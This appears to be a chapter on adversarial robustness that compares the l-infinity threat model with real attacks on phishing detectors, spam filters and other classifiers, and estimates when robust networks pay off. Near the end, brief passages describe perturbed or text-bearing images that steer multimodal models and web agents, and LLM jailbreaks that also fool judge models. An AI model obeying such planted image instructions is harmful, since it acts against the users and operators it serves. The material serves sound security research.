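This holds whatever else S contains, as long as the true label stays the same. After invalid failures are excluded, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still fails on 1,902 of the 10,000 test images. Its risk on this test set is therefore at least about 19% against any attacker who can make all the changes in the 8/255 ball, whether or not the attacker can also rotate images or shift their colours. The bound doesn't apply to attackers who can't control pixels this finely, such as someone who can only put a sticker on an object.

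The inequality gives no upper limit on the risk over S, and the network with lower risk in the ball may have higher risk over S. Suppose one network has 70% robust accuracy in the ball and another has 40%. If the attacker may also rotate the image, these accuracies can't rise, but they could fall to 10% and 35%. A developer who expects rotated images has to test the networks on rotations.

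## How real attacks on classifiers compare with the l-infinity test

Whether a developer should test for rotations, stickers or faint noise depends on who might attack the classifier and how. Security engineers write this down as a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Papers on l-infinity robustness seldom spell theirs out, but their test procedure implies one:

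- The attacker wants any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong label.
- The attacker has a copy of the network and can compute its gradients.
- The attacker must start from an image drawn at random and can't swap it for a more convenient one.
- The attacker sets every pixel value directly, with no camera or printer in between.
- The attacker may change each value by at most ε, usually on the grounds that people must not notice.

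The attacker also moves last. The developer fixes the network, the attack begins, and the developer never gets to respond.

### An attacker who must stay invisible

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that more than fifty papers on defences used a common set of rules like these. They then looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to follow those rules in practice. The table lists their scenarios in order of increasing freedom for the attacker.

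| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit something that looks genuine to people | Walking past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Deliver a message or a working program | Email spam, malware |
| Nothing else: any input will do | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

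In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording filmed from a television screen, and pirates use these tricks. A spammer who sends text as an image makes the image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Attackers can still gain from making faint changes, which are easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone spots them. But an attacker who fails with a faint change can try an obvious one, so the budget ε isn't a limit that real attackers face.

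Real attacks also differ from the l-infinity test in the order of moves. Spammers and filter developers respond to each other for years, and a developer who has samples of an attack can train on them. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that other researchers built after noticing that spammers misspelled telltale words. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it stopped a tactic that spammers were using at the time.

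### Cheaper ways to cause an error

Defence papers often mention a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

Other popular examples have similar problems. An adversarial number plate would cause a reading error, which guarantees that a person reviews the photograph, whereas mud on the plate stops both the camera and the reviewer from reading it. At a guarded checkpoint, specially patterned glasses fool only the camera, while a good prosthetic mask could also fool the guard.

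Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many l-infinity attacks at a budget of 0.3. They changed only the background beyond a narrow margin around each digit. Accuracy fell to 0%, though people could still read the digits. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to cause an error.

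In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered test images, and the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%. An attacker who submits random images would therefore need about 16 tries on average against the robust network and 200 against the ordinary one, so adversarial training has made this attack easier.

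Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with this emphasis in a separate subsection. He argues that security depends less on how many errors exist than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM directly finds an error in most undefended networks, even though the images it produces are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images. Each argument is sound for a different kind of attacker. An attacker with gradients beats the ordinary network almost at once, while one who can only submit photographs has more success against the robust network than against the ordinary one.

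### Phishing pages that passed real detectors

Phishing gives the best evidence about what attackers do, because phishers have money at stake and security companies keep copies of their pages. A phishing page imitates a known brand's site to collect passwords. Some detectors compare a screenshot of each page with the real sites of many brands, so attackers have to fool an image classifier as well as a person.

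For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) obtained data from a security company that runs a phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human analysts. The great majority resembled nothing in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades. They found no sign that anyone had computed gradients. Screenshots of 100 evasive pages are on the paper's website.

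The way the company gathered these pages limits the conclusion. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a commercial detector of this kind sorts pages by its confidence that they imitate a brand:

1. If the confidence is high, the detector marks the page as phishing.
2. If it is low, the detector treats the page as harmless.
3. If it is in between, the page joins a queue for human analysts.

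Researchers who study the analysts' queue see attacks that partly worked, because an attack that fooled the detector completely would get a low score and never reach an analyst. A skilled attacker using gradients would aim for that result, so the sample is likely to miss attacks that would be evidence against the claim in the paper's title.

Draganovic and colleagues took pages from the same middle band and asked 126 people about them without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake. So a page that evades the detector does harm only if it also deceives the user.

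A phishing page doesn't have to be a near-perfect copy of the real page to fool people. In user studies reported in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, people noticed added typing errors but tended to overlook much larger visual changes. This makes sense, since a victim sees only the fake page and has at most a memory of the real one. The l-infinity test measures distance from an original that the victim can't see.

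Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger sample, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They started with 15.7 million phishing addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They could reach 6.1 million of the pages, and after filtering they kept 451,514, which imitated 270 brands. They ran seven published detectors on these pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many of the pages that evaded detection used simple changes, such as removing the logo or altering its colour. One page showed Facebook's name in capitals in a different typeface. Others removed the login form that a detector looked for, or imitated real logos closely enough to confuse the comparison.

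Ji and colleagues also fooled the detectors with small computed perturbations to logos, and perturbations made for one detector often fooled another. So the detectors are vulnerable to the kind of attack the l-infinity test represents, whether or not criminals use it.

This sample contains only pages that somebody reported, and the researchers dropped every group of similar pages with 20 screenshots or fewer, so a page built for a single victim would probably be missing. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied rarer attacks. For ten months they collected phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies, and most came from small, infrequent campaigns. They know of these emails only because the recipients reported them, so their sample excludes any email that its recipient believed.

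The phishing studies provide good evidence that attackers often succeed with visible, low-effort changes, but much weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that such attacks are rare, and they ask for better forensic methods. Even an analyst who has the image may not be able to tell a computed perturbation from compression noise.

Evidence about real attacks on other detectors is even scarcer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that watch network traffic for intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients against such a system. They consider blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack.

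### Surveys and incident databases

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could name only one attack.) The answers show which attacks the organisations worried about, not which ones they had experienced. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and the researchers suggest that physical attacks ranked low because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones.

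Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, and most of them described what had happened:

| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Misleading a trained model (evasion) | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
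| Blank or too vague to classify | 9 |

None of the three evasion cases resembles an l-infinity attack. In one, job applicants flooded a recruitment system to learn what worked. The other two were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

Even in a random sample, three cases out of 139 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities. Nine people declined because they lacked knowledge or exposure, or thought the topic irrelevant to them, which may have raised the measured rate. One declined citing confidentiality, which may have lowered it. Fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew much about attacks on machine learning, so many might not recognise one. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial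 Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another group's finding that awareness of such threats is low because developers put functionality first.

One respondent did describe a deliberate search for errors. Users of a website tried different comments to see which ones its abuse filter let through, and shared what they learned. This is a query attack carried out by hand, and it fits the remark "Real attackers guess", which Apruzzese and colleagues heard from industry participants at a research seminar.

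Public databases, like surveys, record only attacks that someone has noticed and talked about. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues called for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps for ordinary computer attacks. MITRE now runs such a catalogue, called ATLAS, but it includes demonstrations by researchers as well as crimes, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often attacks happen. In one criminal case, two people in China deceived a tax office's face-recognition system by replacing the phone's camera feed with synthetic video, which they could do without any limit on pixel changes.

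Under-reporting affects subtle attacks most. Suppose 900 attacks succeed using visible tricks and 100 succeed using imperceptible perturbations. If victims notice half of the visible attacks but only 5% of the imperceptible ones, a database would receive 450 reports of visible attacks and 5 of imperceptible ones. Imperceptible attacks would make up 1.1% of the reports but 10% of the attacks. These percentages are invented, but reports will understate the share of imperceptible attacks because victims notice them less often.

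### How much access attackers have

Critics most often question the assumption that an attacker has full access to the network. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. Outsiders had enough access for a white-box attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.

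The researchers also asked how many inputs an outsider could submit. The table lists the answers next to the smallest number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
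| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image. Between 17% and 24% of the surveyed practitioners allowed that many queries. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, Slack groups and personal contacts, mostly in Europe and North America. Each respondent described one project, so a small internal tool counts as much as a filter that checks billions of images.

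The low figure for full access also offers only limited reassurance, because an attacker can use a transfer attack without access to the target's weights. The attacker trains a substitute network or downloads one of the growing number of open-weight models, runs PGD on it, and submits the resulting image to the target. Of the practitioners, 48.1% fine-tuned a third-party model. If an attacker can guess which public model they started from, its weights may serve as a good substitute.

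Some companies give users the classifier itself. Chrome, for example, runs phishing classifiers on the user's own computer, where a determined attacker can extract them. A research group broke an earlier version in 2016, and Miao and colleagues (2023) found that the same technique still got past one of the two classifiers in the newer version. At that time, Google's detection was producing more than 3.5 million warnings a week.

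Attackers without access to gradients can also use trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an attack that uses gradients to pick promising changes to a file, then tests many candidates and keeps the best. The paper suggests that a real attacker could choose the candidates at random instead and otherwise proceed the same way.

The number of queries is only a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past black-box detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, yet the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who is paid by results might well prefer the quicker method.

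Deployed classifiers are also part of larger systems, so a robust accuracy score for one network measures only one component. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, which combine machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block bulk activity, including repeated queries, and deep learning matters most in the lowest layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker may never learn which input caused which decision.

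Full access is the easiest of the l-infinity test's assumptions to defend. Any perturbation that a transfer or query attack finds inside the ball is also available to an attacker with full access. The adversarial risk therefore covers all these attackers, and the developer doesn't have to guess what they know or how many queries they can make. However, the score may greatly overstate what a weak attacker can achieve. The restriction to the ball can't be justified in the same way, because it leaves out attacks that take less effort than those it covers.

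### Physical objects and models that read images

A physical attacker changes an object, and a camera turns the object into pixels. The change has to fool the classifier from different distances and angles and in different lighting. It also tends to be large and confined to one place, such as stickers on a sign or a patterned pair of glasses, which puts it far outside the 8/255 ball.

Some of the test's assumptions do hold for multimodal models, which take both images and text. Researchers have shown that small, bounded changes to an image's pixels can steer what such a model writes, and can redirect agents that act on web pages or screenshots. An attacker who uploads a picture to a website controls its pixels exactly, with no camera in between. Many of these models use public image encoders, which the attacker can use to compute gradients. The attacker may also have a reason to keep the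 changes subtle, if the picture is a product photograph that customers will see.

But the attacker still doesn't have to stay within the l-infinity bound. If no person looks at the image, the attacker can use any image, or write instructions in it as visible text. A multimodal model that resists changes of 8/255 may still be vulnerable to these other attacks.

### Why the newer problems are harder to measure

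The l-infinity test has the advantage of being comparatively easy to define and evaluate. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on large language models (LLMs) pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those posed by attacks on classifiers. Attacks on LLMs include "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse.

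It is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded against a language model than against a classifier, because a classifier's answer is right or wrong, but there is no formal definition of a harmful paragraph. Researchers often ask another language model to judge. That judge may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and attacks can fool it as well. A defence that filters outputs with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

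The set of allowed attacks on a language model has no natural limit. Researchers restricted attacks on image classifiers to a ball around the original image, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack. A language model should refuse to give dangerous instructions whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt to stay close to. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the language model. Allowing this against an image classifier would make the test pointless, since the attacker could train it to be wrong.

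The worst case is also harder to find for language models than for image classifiers. PGD can change a pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but text consists of discrete symbols with no values in between. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find better attacks on language models than automatic methods do. Automatic attacks had overtaken people on image classifiers. Developers also change their online models without notice, so nobody can be sure that a repeated test runs on the same system.

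These comparisons partly support the l-infinity test. Rando and colleagues value robustness in a norm ball because it allows numerical comparison. They also call it a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they doubt that researchers will do better on problems they can't state precisely. Goodfellow and colleagues had chosen the norm ball as an easily measured toy problem in the hope that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that this hadn't happened.

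L-infinity robustness would be worth measuring and improving even if no attacker ever used PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes it as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Networks that outperform people on ordinary images can drop to random guessing after small perturbations, so they evidently reach their decisions differently from people.

Official guidance leaves the choice of test open. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers will have to address adversarial examples where appropriate, using measures that suit the circumstances and risks,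 but the article doesn't specify a norm, a budget or a minimum score. A developer who offers robust accuracy at 8/255 as evidence would still have to explain why it is relevant to the system's likely attackers.

### From a score to an expected error rate

Suppose that attackers perturb a share q of the inputs. If a network's clean error is e and its error under attack is a, its expected error is

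(1 − q) · e + q · a.

The table applies this to three CIFAR-10 networks. The robust one is the record-holder, with e = 6.4% and a = 24.72%. The other two are ordinary networks that fail on every attacked image. One is the best ordinary model of any design, with a clean error of 0.5%. The other has a clean error of 4.66%, the figure *VanillaBench* uses for WRN-70-16, a design related to the record-holder's.

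| Share attacked (q) | Best ordinary network | Related ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 9.4% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 14.2% | 8.2% |

The robust network makes fewer errors than the related ordinary one once attackers perturb more than about 2.3% of the images. Compared with the best ordinary network, it makes fewer errors only above about 7.3%. A developer free to use any design should compare with the best ordinary network.

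Gilmer and colleagues reproduced an earlier calculation of the same kind, in which a defence called adversarial logit pairing (ALP) was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defence in the comparison was never the best choice, however often attackers were present. Other researchers later defeated ALP with a stronger attack, so its true break-even point was higher. Any error in the measured robust accuracy also makes the calculated break-even point wrong.

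If an attacked error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even condition for a robust network becomes

q > c / (c + k · r),

where c is the loss of clean accuracy and r is the robust accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Cost of an attacked error (k) | Break-even against best ordinary network | Against related ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 19% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
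| 10 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.02% |

A high k suits a system where one successful attack lets an intruder into a building, while a low k suits errors that people catch before they do harm, such as the phishing pages that most participants in Draganovic and colleagues' study recognised.

If only a share s of the attacks stays inside the l-infinity ball, and the rest, such as rotations or stickers, defeat both networks, the condition is

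q > c / (c + k · s · r).

The break-even points depend only on the product of k and s. If attacked errors are ten times as harmful as ordinary ones but only a tenth of the attacks stay inside the ball, the break-even points return to 7.3% and 2.3%. If no attacker uses small perturbations, s is zero and l-infinity robustness gives no reason to choose the robust network.

The field studies don't give values for q or s. Grosse and colleagues counted practitioners who had ever seen an attack, not the share of inputs that attackers alter. The phishing samples contain only malicious pages that someone caught. A company could estimate q by having people check a random sample of its own traffic, including inputs the classifier confidently accepted, but they would have trouble spotting imperceptible perturbations.

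The sum also treats q as fixed, but attackers respond to what works. If a company switches to a robust network, some may give up and others may turn to methods outside the ball, so both q and s could fall. Attackers may also try more than once. If an attacker can use any picture from the test set, and the network resists the attack on 75.28% of them, the chance that at least one of ten random pictures works is 94%. A robust accuracy of 75% therefore only briefly delays someone who needs any one prohibited picture to get through, though it may stop someone who has to get a particular picture past the filter.

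Averages over a test set also hide which errors occur. The factor k gives all attacked errors the same weight, but real attackers choose the errors that benefit them. If a filter's robust accuracy is 90% on harmless pictures and 30% on prohibited ones, and one picture in a hundred is prohibited, its overall robust accuracy is 89.4%, but an attacker can get 70% of the prohibited pictures through.
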